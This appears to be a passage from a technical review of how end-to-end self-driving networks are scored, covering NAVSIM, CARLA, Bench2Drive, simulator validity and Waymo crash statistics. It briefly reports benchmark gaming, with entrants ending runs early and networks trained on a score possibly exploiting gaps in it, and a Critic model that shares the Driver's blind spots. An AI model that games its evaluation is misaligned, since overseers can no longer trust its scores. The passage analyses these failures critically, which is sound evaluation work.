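In *NAVSIM* (2024), Daniel Dauner and colleagues replaced distance from the human path with a short simulation. The network sees one real moment and plans four seconds ahead. A simulated controller then follows the plan, with ten updates a second, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. The resulting PDM score (PDMS), named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner, is
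$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

The two multiplied terms act as penalties. NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car is to blame for hitting a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The other three terms form a weighted average. EP (ego progress) compares the distance covered with an estimate of the farthest the car could safely have gone, TTC (time to collision) drops to 0 if the car comes too close to a collision at any moment, and C (comfort) penalises harsh movements.

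Here is the calculation for the street with the parked car, assuming that the human driver's speed was the fastest safe one:

| Path | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which hits the parked car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, which passes it slowly | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Passing at full speed with a near miss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Not moving at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |

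The score ranks A and B correctly, and B loses only a few points, for progress, by differing from the human driver. The last two rows have equal scores because progress and time to collision have the same weight. Dauner and colleagues report that the top three entries in their 2024 competition kept their places when all the weights were equal. This suggests that the ranking is robust to the choice of weights, but it does not justify treating a near miss as no worse than standing still.

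NAVSIM also addresses the excess of easy scenes. Dauner and colleagues removed scenes where keeping a constant speed and direction scored above 0.8, and those where the human driver scored below 0.8, which often indicated faulty labels. In the remaining test scenes, keeping a constant speed and direction scores 20.6 out of 100, a blind network 65.6, and several networks with cameras about 84. The blind network's score is still high for a system that cannot see its surroundings, but it is no longer competitive with the networks that use cameras.

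The largest remaining gap is compounding error, which NAVSIM does not measure because the network plans only once and gets no new sensor input as the car moves. Other road users do not react to the car either. NAVSIM is therefore open-loop in the sense that matters for a safety case, although some papers, such as *FlowR2A* (2026), describe its score as closed-loop because a simulated controller follows the path. The score tracks closed-loop results better than displacement error does, though imperfectly. The original version also leaves out traffic lights and stop signs, and Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that it gives little weight to what happens behind the car.

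Averaging across scenes creates further problems. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against reconstructing the overall score from the published averages of its parts. For example, if one of two scenes ends in a collision and the other off the road, both score 0, but multiplying the average collision and off-road scores (0.5 × 0.5) could give as much as 0.25. A network can also average a high score despite crashing in some scenes. In *Driving on Registers* (2026), the best version of the DrivoR network scored 94.6, close to the human drivers' 94.8. Its average for NC was 99.1%, which implies at-fault collisions in at least 0.9% of scenes, or roughly 100 of the 12,000. The human drivers had none, partly because the filter removed any scene in which they would have. Most of the points they lost were for making less progress than the reference planner.

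Some developers now use the NAVSIM score as a reward in reinforcement learning, according to Yang and colleagues. A high score from a network trained this way is weaker evidence of good driving, because the network may have learned to exploit whatever the formula leaves out.

### The extended score and shifted scenes

The second version of NAVSIM, from 2025, corrects some of those omissions. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives its extended score as
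$$\text{EPDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{TL}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{C}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$
The new multipliers are for driving in the right direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TL), and the weighted average now includes lane keeping (LK) and extended comfort (EC). A car that runs a red light without hitting anyone could have scored 1 under the old formula but now scores 0.

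Wang and colleagues explain that the extended score also waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This is sensible when the driver crossed a line to get round a broken-down lorry, or when the map was wrong. But if the driver ran a red light, the network can run it too without a penalty.

The other change, pseudo-simulation, targets compounding error. It adds scenes with the car shifted or rotated from its recorded position, so the network must plan from places where the human driver never was. Codevilla and colleagues' results with side cameras suggest that such scenes should make the score more informative. However, the benchmark's designers choose the shifts in advance. A network that drifts in some other way, or recovers from one shift but gets into trouble ten seconds later, can still score well. No camera recorded the new views, so they must also be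 synthesised, and a network may respond differently to synthetic images.

### The Rater Feedback Score

NAVSIM's rules don't cover everything that makes driving good, such as how much room to give a wobbling cyclist. Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset (WOD-E2E) focuses on rare situations, and Guan and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that account for human preferences. For its Rater Feedback Score, people rate several possible paths in a scene out of ten. A network's score depends on the ratings of the paths its own path comes close to.

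Suppose raters give 9 to slowing down and leaving the cyclist plenty of room, 7 to waiting behind, and 3 to squeezing past. A network that waits would earn about 7 even if the recorded driver overtook, though the same plan would have a large displacement error. The score therefore allows more than one good answer, and it also includes judgements that nobody has managed to write as rules.

The score still depends on distance from the rated paths. A path can be close to a highly rated one and clip an obstacle that the rated path just avoids, as path A did with the parked car. A good path that nobody rated may score poorly. The ratings are also people's opinions of a plan and have no established relationship to the chance of a crash. The test again doesn't carry out the network's plan, so the network never has to respond to what would follow.

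### What an open-loop score can support in a safety case

An open-loop score can support a narrow claim, such as "Starting from positions that human drivers reached, the network plans four seconds of driving without an at-fault collision in at least 99.9% of scenes like those in the test set." The safety case needs other evidence for what happens after those four seconds, for situations that result from the network's own driving, and for how other people respond to it.

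Even if a network completed all 12,000 NAVSIM test scenes without a collision, the reasoning used for the shuttle's 3,000 clean runs would give 95% confidence only in a rate below one collision per 4,000 scenes, or about four and a half hours of driving at four seconds per scene. The scenes are harder than ordinary traffic, so this figure does not translate directly into a crash rate. They are also not independent, since *SparseDriveV2* reports that the test set comes from only 136 longer scenes. If results within each longer scene were perfectly correlated, the evidence would support only a rate below about one in 45.

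Developers also have to keep the test scenes out of their design decisions. *S2Planner* points out that NAVSIM has no standard validation set (scenes reserved for choosing between versions of a network), so developers must set one aside from the training data. If a team instead tries 50 versions on the test scenes and reports the best score, that score will overstate how well the network performs on new scenes.

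Open-loop tests are better at showing that a network is bad than that it is good. A plan that goes through a pedestrian from an ordinary position is a serious failure, even though the tests don't capture compounding error or reactive traffic. The tests are also more useful for comparing versions of one network than for comparing different designs. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures within one family of networks as data and computing power increased, but not across architectures. A developer can therefore rerun the recorded scenes after each retraining, check individual failures as well as the average, and hold back any version that plans a collision the previous one avoided.

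## Scores in simulation where actions have consequences

Closed-loop evaluation scores a policy while its actions determine what it sees next. A simulator does this by drawing the camera images for the car's current position. The network plans a path from them, a controller turns the path into steering and braking, and the simulator moves the car and the traffic forward by a fraction of a second before drawing the next images. A network that drifts out of its lane has to drive from there, so the test includes the compounding error that tests on recorded drives leave out.

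### The CARLA driving score

The public leaderboard for CARLA, an open-source simulator, gives each route a driving score of $R_i P_i$. Route completion $R_i$ is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The infraction penalty $P_i$ starts at 1 and decreases with every infraction. The overall score is the average driving score over all routes.

Two versions of the penalty are in use. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiply the score by a factor $p_j$ for each infraction of type $j$, while CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* add up coefficients $c_j$ instead. If $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, then
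$$P_i^{(2.0)}=\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},\qquad P_i^{(2.1)}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}.$$

| Infraction | Factor $p_j$ (2.0) | Coefficient $c_j$ (2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |
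| Taking over four minutes in a blocked scenario | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Driving too slowly (maximum, at each quarter of the route) | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Two policies can get the same score even if only one of them hits a pedestrian. Suppose policy A drives slowly and commits no infractions, but it stops at a busy junction halfway along the route and never finds a gap, so the simulator ends the run. Policy B drives fast and finishes the route, but hits one pedestrian. Without the speed penalty, A scores 50 × 1 = 50. B scores 100 × 0.5 = 50 under version 2.0 and 100/(1 + 1) = 50 under version 2.1.

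The speed penalty can push a slow car's score below B's. A car that finishes the whole route without an infraction, but far more slowly than surrounding traffic, can receive the maximum penalty four times. Its score is then 24 under version 2.0 (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24) and 38 under version 2.1.

CARLA changed its scoring formula in March 2025 because entrants had learned to score higher by ending their runs early. Under version 2.0, a car that hits another vehicle once in every quarter of the route scores 13 if it finishes and 18 if it stops halfway, after two collisions. Under version 2.1, it scores 26 for finishing and 21 for stopping. If infractions come at a steady rate, driving further always raises the score under the new formula. Stopping just before a difficult stretch can still give a higher score, since a car with a clean record after 60% of the route would drop from 60 to 42 if it hit two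 vehicles while completing the rest.

### Bench2Drive and the best scores of late 2026

Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA in 2024, has become the usual closed-loop test for end-to-end networks. It has 220 test routes covering 44 kinds of situation, an average of five routes each. One of its measures, the success rate, is the share of routes the car completes in the allotted time without a traffic violation, according to *BLUE* (2026). The benchmark also breaks this rate down by five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying signs. Its training recordings span 12 simulated towns and 23 weather conditions, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

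Papers on Bench2Drive still multiply penalties as in version 2.0, but most follow a protocol that allows more time and measures slow driving separately, as efficiency, instead of penalizing it in the driving score. Wang and colleagues note that the network Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 with the speed penalty and 73.86 without it, so two results may not be comparable even if both are called driving scores.

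By November 2026 the leading scores were close to the maximum. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a driving score of 97.71 and success on 204 of 220 routes (92.73%), one more than PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that receives the true position of everything in the simulation. *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported an average score of 96.52 over three training runs of a network without such additions.

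ROSE-Drive adds several components to a finished driving network called AutoMoT, so it is not a pure end-to-end system. The additions are object detection and tracking that reuse the network's own camera and lidar features, a vision-language model that proposes tasks, a library of programmed driving skills and a safety filter. AutoMoT alone completed 75.45% of the routes. The team used some of the benchmark's routes to improve the added components, so fairer figures come from a new set of 220 routes with the same 44 kinds of situation. An early version reached 95.1 and 88.6% on these routes before the team had revised anything for them.

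The same approach scores much lower on longer routes. On Longest6, a set of 36 routes that the team kept out of development, AutoMoT scored 25 alone and 52 with the final wrapper. The wrapped system covered 91% of the distance, so most of the lost points came from infractions. Bench2Drive's routes are about 100 to 200 metres long, with one main hazard each. If failures were independent, a car that handles each hazard cleanly 92.73% of the time would get through ten in a row only 47% of the time.

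The software that runs a benchmark can distort scores too. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller often discards the network's steering and aims the car at the next point on the route instead. They switched this off and tested two networks on a ten-route subset:

| Driver | Default controller | Network's own steering |
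|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |
| No sensors, steers to the next route point at 5 metres per second | 48.57 | not applicable |

The program in the last row, the closed-loop counterpart of the blind network on nuScenes, ignored everything around it and still came within five points of two well-known networks. Of the eight systems that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran on all 220 routes, only UniAD and VAD use the default controller, so the fault does not affect every entry. The researchers also found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still (correlation 0.97).

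### Whether NAVSIM predicts the driving score

Closed-loop tests are slow, and their scores vary by around 5 points between runs of the same network. A quick open-loop score that predicted their results would therefore be valuable. Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 driving networks and found eight with complete scores on both Bench2Drive and the original version of NAVSIM.

They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. If $d_i$ is the difference between a network's two ranks and $n$ is the number of networks, then
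$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$
For the total NAVSIM score, the squared differences add up to 8, so $\rho = 1-48/504 \approx 0.90$. The two benchmarks order 3 of the 28 pairs of networks differently. SafeDrive is third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, and DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 swap first and second place.

Eight networks leave a lot of uncertainty. A standard approximation converts the correlation to $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$, adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, which is 0.88 here, and converts the results back:

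| NAVSIM score | Rank correlation with driving score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.98 |
| Progress | 0.83 | 0.31 to 0.97 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.71 | 0.02 to 0.94 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 | −0.20 to 0.91 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 | −0.38 to 0.88 |

The total score is almost certainly related to the driving score, but the data do not reliably show which sub-scores correlate with it more strongly. The intervals overlap, but that alone does not show whether the correlations differ, because they all come from the same eight networks. Williams's test, which allows for this, finds a borderline difference between the correlations for progress and collisions (p ≈ 0.05). But the difference depends heavily on SafeDrive, which has the best collision score of the eight. Without it, the correlation for collisions rises from 0.45 to 0.67 and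 the p-value rises to about 0.2.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall to a Bench2Drive penalty for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful, because the protocol behind these scores leaves out the speed penalty and SafeDrive has the third-best progress score of the eight networks. All eight score between 97.8 and 99.5 on NAVSIM's collision term, which is too little variation to conclude from these correlations that avoiding collisions matters little.

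### The simulator's validity as a separate claim

The study shows how well one test predicts another, but both tests are proxies for driving on real roads. A safety case that relies on simulation needs an explicit claim that a network which rarely fails in the simulator will rarely fail on the roads of its ODD. More simulated driving cannot support that claim. For example, a network might complete a million simulated crossings without a failure because the simulator never renders low sun, which causes one failure in every 1,000 real crossings. The million runs reduce the statistical uncertainty about the network's failure rate in the simulator, but they don't change its failure rate on real roads.

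The claim has at least three parts, each of which needs its own evidence.

**Images.** The network should respond to a rendered street as it would to the real one, and a picture that looks convincing to a person may not ensure this. Engineers can test the rendering by recreating a recorded moment, giving the network the original and rendered images, and comparing the paths it plans. They need to repeat the test after retraining because the new weights may be sensitive to different flaws in the rendering.

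Replayed traffic does not react to the car, as in open-loop tests. If other road users do react, the result depends on how. Simulated drivers who always brake for the car make an aggressive merge look safe, while drivers who never give way can leave the car stuck even when it is driving sensibly. Evidence that the simulated drivers are realistic would include a comparison with real drivers' responses to the same manoeuvre, such as how often they let a merging car in.

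A car travelling at 15 metres per second stops in 14 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s², but it needs 22.5 metres on a wet road that allows only 5 m/s². Computing time also matters. Huang and colleagues ran CARLA synchronously, so simulated time paused until the software finished each step. In a separate timing test on a powerful graphics card, the slowest tenth of their best system's steps each took at least 340 milliseconds. A real car at 15 metres per second would travel about 5 metres in that time.

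### Reconstructed streets and learned world models

Building a simulator from recordings of real drives can make it more realistic. *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper about adapting the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, uses three simulators of this kind: AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. They reconstruct recorded scenes and render what the cameras would have seen if the car had taken a different path. HUGSIM represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. The images respond to the car's actions, but other road users may not; in the AlpaSim tests, they repeat their recorded movements.

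In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the traffic as well as the streets. They filmed 15 intersections in Beijing for over 100 hours with roadside cameras, chose 800 traffic scenes, and rebuilt them in CARLA with matching road layouts, buildings, weather and light. They too replay the recorded traffic, arguing that current models of reactive drivers can behave erratically at crowded junctions and that there are no reliable criteria for judging whether the reactions are realistic.

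Their cameras also recorded people and vehicles that a car at street level would not have seen. When the team removed everything hidden from the test car's own cameras, VAD's driving score rose from 62.29 to 65.89 and UniAD's from 77.62 to 78.49, although a third network's fell slightly. A simulator built only from a car's own recordings may therefore make some streets seem easier to drive than they are, because it leaves out people and vehicles the car's cameras could not see.

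A learned world model is a network that generates the scene itself and predicts how it will change, including in response to the car's actions. Waymo uses generative models to produce camera and lidar data from a compact description of the scene, and can change the weather or the time of day with a text prompt. This makes it possible to test situations that nobody has recorded. But nearly all recorded driving ends without a crash, so a world model trained on it may learn that the other car always moves out of the way. It may then show the other car avoiding a collision that the driving network's plan should have caused.

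Little evidence connects these simulators to real driving. *DriveE2E* reports driving scores for networks trained and tested on CARLA images, so the scores rank networks within the simulator but do not show how those networks would drive at the real junctions. Waymo describes its simulations as highly realistic and physically correct but gives no figures comparing them with real drives. Guan and colleagues list validating world models among the field's open problems.

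A convincing comparison would use the same version of a network in simulation and on the road. Before a release, the developer could use the simulator to predict how many times per 1,000 kilometres the car will brake hard or come within half a metre of a cyclist in a particular district, then check the prediction against the fleet's records. These events happen often enough to count, unlike serious crashes. Even if the predicted and recorded rates agreed, that would be only indirect evidence of how well the simulator predicts crashes.

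### When the driver, the simulator and the judge share a base model

In its published design, Waymo adapts one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, into a Driver that plans the car's path, a Simulator that generates the tests, and a Critic that judges the driving. It then trains smaller models to imitate each of them. When the Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them. The Simulator then tests the new version, and the Critic checks whether the fix worked.

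The objection is that the Driver, Simulator and Critic may all have inherited the same blind spot from the base model. If the base model tends to misclassify a person lying in the road as a bag of rubbish, the Driver may fail to stop, the Simulator may rarely generate such a person, and the Critic may not flag driving on as an error. If the Driver mishandles one situation in 10,000 and the Critic independently misses one error in 100, one situation in a million goes wrong undetected. If the Critic also shares the Driver's blind spot in half of the mishandled situations, the figure rises to about one in 20,000, or 50 times as many.

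A good reply to part of this objection is that a judge can use what happened afterwards, so it does not need to understand a scene as well as a driver does. The Simulator explicitly records where objects are, so an ordinary program can detect a collision without relying on the Critic. Waymo also has evidence from outside the loop, from more than 200 million driverless miles on real roads and from rider feedback. Waymo warns that without a strong Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework", and that driverless operation reveals situations that simulations may smooth over.

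The reply works best for errors that have visible consequences and have already happened on the road. It is weaker for a new version of the Driver that has not yet driven anywhere, and for dangers the Simulator does not generate, since no program can detect a collision with a person who is not in the scene. Waymo or an outside assessor could measure the overlap directly by collecting real crashes and near misses that people have labelled, keeping them out of the training data for all three systems, and counting how many of the Driver's errors on them the Critic catches.

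### From a driving score to a rate of harm

A driving score would not be a rate of harm per mile even if the simulator were perfectly realistic. For a stated ODD, that rate is roughly
$$\text{harm per mile}=\sum_s \lambda_s\, q_s\, h_s,$$
where $\lambda_s$ is how often the car meets situation $s$ per mile, $q_s$ is the chance that it crashes in that situation, and $h_s$ is the average harm from such a crash.

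Bench2Drive does not measure $\lambda_s$, because its designers chose the routes to cover many kinds of situation and not to match how often each one occurs. Two networks that each fail one route out of 220 both have a success rate of 99.5%, but they could fail at very different rates on the road. If one has difficulty with a kind of crossing that a city car meets every 10 miles, the other with a kind it meets every 10,000 miles, and each fails there one time in five, the first goes wrong every 50 miles on average and the second every 50,000.

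The benchmark also estimates $q_s$ only roughly. With five routes per situation, five clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 45%, at 95% confidence. For $h_s$, CARLA's penalty for hitting a pedestrian is the same at walking pace as at 50 kilometres an hour.

CARLA's leaderboard reports infractions per kilometre, but that figure depends on how closely the designers spaced the hazards along the routes, so it isn't a crash rate for ordinary driving. A developer can use a driving score to compare versions of a network and to find situations it handles badly. To estimate harm per mile, the developer would have to keep the results for each situation separate, run far more than five tests of each, measure how often each occurs in real traffic, and show that failures in the simulator match failures on real roads.

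## Crash and intervention rates on the road

Data from real roads don't depend on how realistic a simulator is, but developers publish three kinds that are easy to confuse: crashes with nobody at the wheel, crashes with a driver supervising, and interventions by that driver. Most of the data are American and use miles (1 mile is about 1.6 kilometres).

Suppose a hypothetical car makes an error that would cause a crash every 5,000 miles, and its driver catches 999 of every 1,000 such errors. The car crashes once every 5 million miles with the driver supervising, and would crash once every 5,000 miles without one. If the driver also takes over every 50 miles, mostly because the car is hesitating or annoying someone, the intervention rate is 100,000 times the supervised crash rate. A safety case for driverless operation needs the unsupervised crash rate, which can't be calculated from the other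 two rates.

Better software can make a supervised car crash more often. Suppose a new version makes a dangerous error only once every 50,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches only 98% of these errors. The car now crashes every 2.5 million miles, twice as often as before. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, expect drivers to become less able to intervene as the learned software improves, because they will trust the car more and pay less attention. They also warn against using the intervention rate to measure safety, since a company judged by it has a reason to reduce interventions instead of crashes.

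### PilotNet's autonomy percentage

NVIDIA used interventions to score PilotNet, an early network that turned camera images into steering. The test used about three hours and 100 miles of recorded driving. A simulator altered the recorded images to approximate the view from wherever PilotNet had steered. Whenever the simulated car was more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted an intervention and reset the car's position. Bojarski and colleagues assumed that a real driver would need six seconds to take over, recentre the car and restart the system, which gives
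$$\text{autonomy}=\left(1-\frac{6\times\text{number of interventions}}{\text{elapsed time in seconds}}\right)\times 100\%.$$
For example, ten interventions in 600 seconds take up 60 seconds, so the autonomy is 90%.

PilotNet's autonomy score counts each intervention as six seconds of lost autonomy, so a car that needs one every minute still scores 90%. PilotNet's 98% on a typical road drive would mean 12 interventions an hour. It also drove 10 miles of a New Jersey motorway without any, but that is too short a distance to learn much about risk.

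The percentage mainly measures convenience, because it records how much of a journey the driver spends steering. Every intervention counts as six seconds, whether the car was drifting across an empty lane or towards an oncoming lorry. Large differences in safety also barely change the percentage. At 25 miles an hour, a car that needed an intervention every 5,260 miles would have an autonomy of 99.9992%, while one that needed an intervention every 526,000 miles, about as often as American drivers have a reported crash, would have 99.99999%.

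Interventions are more useful as data if engineers work out what would have happened without them. They can replay each one in simulation, let the network keep driving, and count how many end in a crash. This gives an estimate of the crash rate without a safety driver, though its accuracy depends on the simulator's.

### The miles needed to support a rate

Crashes are harder to collect because they are rare. If a car has a constant probability $F$ of a fatality in each mile, and the miles are independent, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the rate is no higher than $F$, a developer needs enough miles for that chance to fall to $1-C$:
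$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}\approx\frac{3}{F}\quad\text{for } C=0.95.$$

This is the same calculation that gave 3,000 clean runs for the shuttle with a failure rate of one in 1,000. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied it to the US human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They also calculated the miles for injuries and crashes, and for two harder questions:

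| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US human rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without an event to support a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement (with an 80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

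The same 100 cars could cover 3.9 million miles in about two months, but to pass they would have to injure nobody in that distance. Even a fleet with 80% fewer injuries than human drivers would average 0.6 injuries over those miles, so it would have only about a 55% chance of passing. In the test for fatalities, a single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

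The human fatality rate also changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which lowers the required distance to about 224 million miles. Kalra and Paddock warn that a comparison with any one year may not hold later, and that uncertainty about the human rate increases the miles needed.

### Which miles still count after retraining

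The formula assumes a constant $F$, but miles driven with the old weights are not a sample of the retrained network's driving. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that tests must use the same software version to support a reliability claim, and that each version needs some road testing of its own.

Even a very large fleet would struggle to drive the 275 million miles required for the death calculation with a single version of the network. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. If a fleet of that size received new weights every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. That is more than enough for the injury calculation, but to reach the 275 million, the developer would have to keep the same weights for 16 months.

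Zhao and colleagues partly defend counting miles driven with earlier versions of the network. If a simpler safety system, separate from the learned software, prevents most crashes, the car's overall crash rate may stay roughly constant while the network changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a new network makes different errors for the safety system to catch. The argument does not apply to a pure end-to-end network, which has no such system.

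Their main proposal is conservative Bayesian inference, which combines road miles with whatever confidence the developer had beforehand. Let $\varepsilon$ be the death rate the engineers aimed for, $\theta$ their confidence that they achieved it, and $p$ the rate they want to rule out exceeding. Many detailed beliefs fit those numbers, and the method picks the least favourable one. With no deaths, the worst case is that the true rate is either exactly $\varepsilon$ or just above $p$. For small rates, the confidence after $n$ miles is then at least
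$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

Suppose the engineers aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and are 90% confident that they succeeded. Before any road testing, the odds that they succeeded are 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, requires roughly doubling those odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are only 10% confident, the odds start at 1 to 9 and must increase 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles without a death, far more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

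The argument therefore depends on what justifies the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest backup channels that use no machine learning and are simple enough to verify by ordinary methods. The developer of a pure end-to-end network has only simulation and similar evidence, which seems unlikely to justify 90% confidence in a death rate one hundredth of the human rate.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a related method for applying driving evidence from one situation to another. Its example is a car that has driven through winter without failure and will now drive through summer in the same city. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below one in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. In supporting a claim that the summer rate is below one in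 1,000, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises the confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. More winter driving would barely raise it further, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether winter results apply to summer.

In that example the car itself does not change, and the researchers leave software updates for future work. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the same kind of reasoning to new versions, but the assessor still has to justify a level of confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. For a retrained network, that justification would have to come from rerunning recorded scenes and simulations, and a regression those tests miss would leave the assessor overconfident.

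Developers can also limit exposure while they collect new miles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers need to justify only a short period of operation for a small deployment, then use its clean record to support a larger one. A developer could restart this process with each new set of weights.

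### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the most driverless miles with published crash data. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

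The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts in the same areas, leaving out motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The published percentages and differences imply these counts:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
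|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation that treats the human benchmark as known, so they account for chance variation but not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

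The reductions vary by crash type. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, from 169 to 88, since a car can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo's researchers published peer-reviewed versions of this comparison at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The 7.1-million-mile version found 80% fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), so the result has held up over nearly 40 times that distance.

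An outside team also found a large reduction. For *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police if the car had no costly sensors or company name on it. Over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often.

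The results were less consistent across cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two figures for San Francisco measure different outcomes over different periods, and the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area without adjusting for the busier neighbourhoods where Waymo operates. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about the size of the reduction in any one city.

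Critics also object, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), that the comparison is between new cars with expensive sensors and an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the difference may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. Insurance data address much of this objection. In a study of 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

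According to the previous edition of Waymo's figures, the benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night, and Waymo's cities have no significant snow. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. But airbag deployments, which depend less on how many people are on board, fell by the same 82%.

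The difference between the two editions gives a rough injury-crash rate for the newest software. If Waymo did not revise its earlier counts, there were about 27 injury crashes in the 50.7 million miles added in spring 2026, or 0.53 per million miles (95% interval about 0.35 to 0.78). The rate up to then was 0.71, and the human benchmark is 3.77. A single quarter is therefore enough to show that recent versions have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not that they have fewer than earlier versions.

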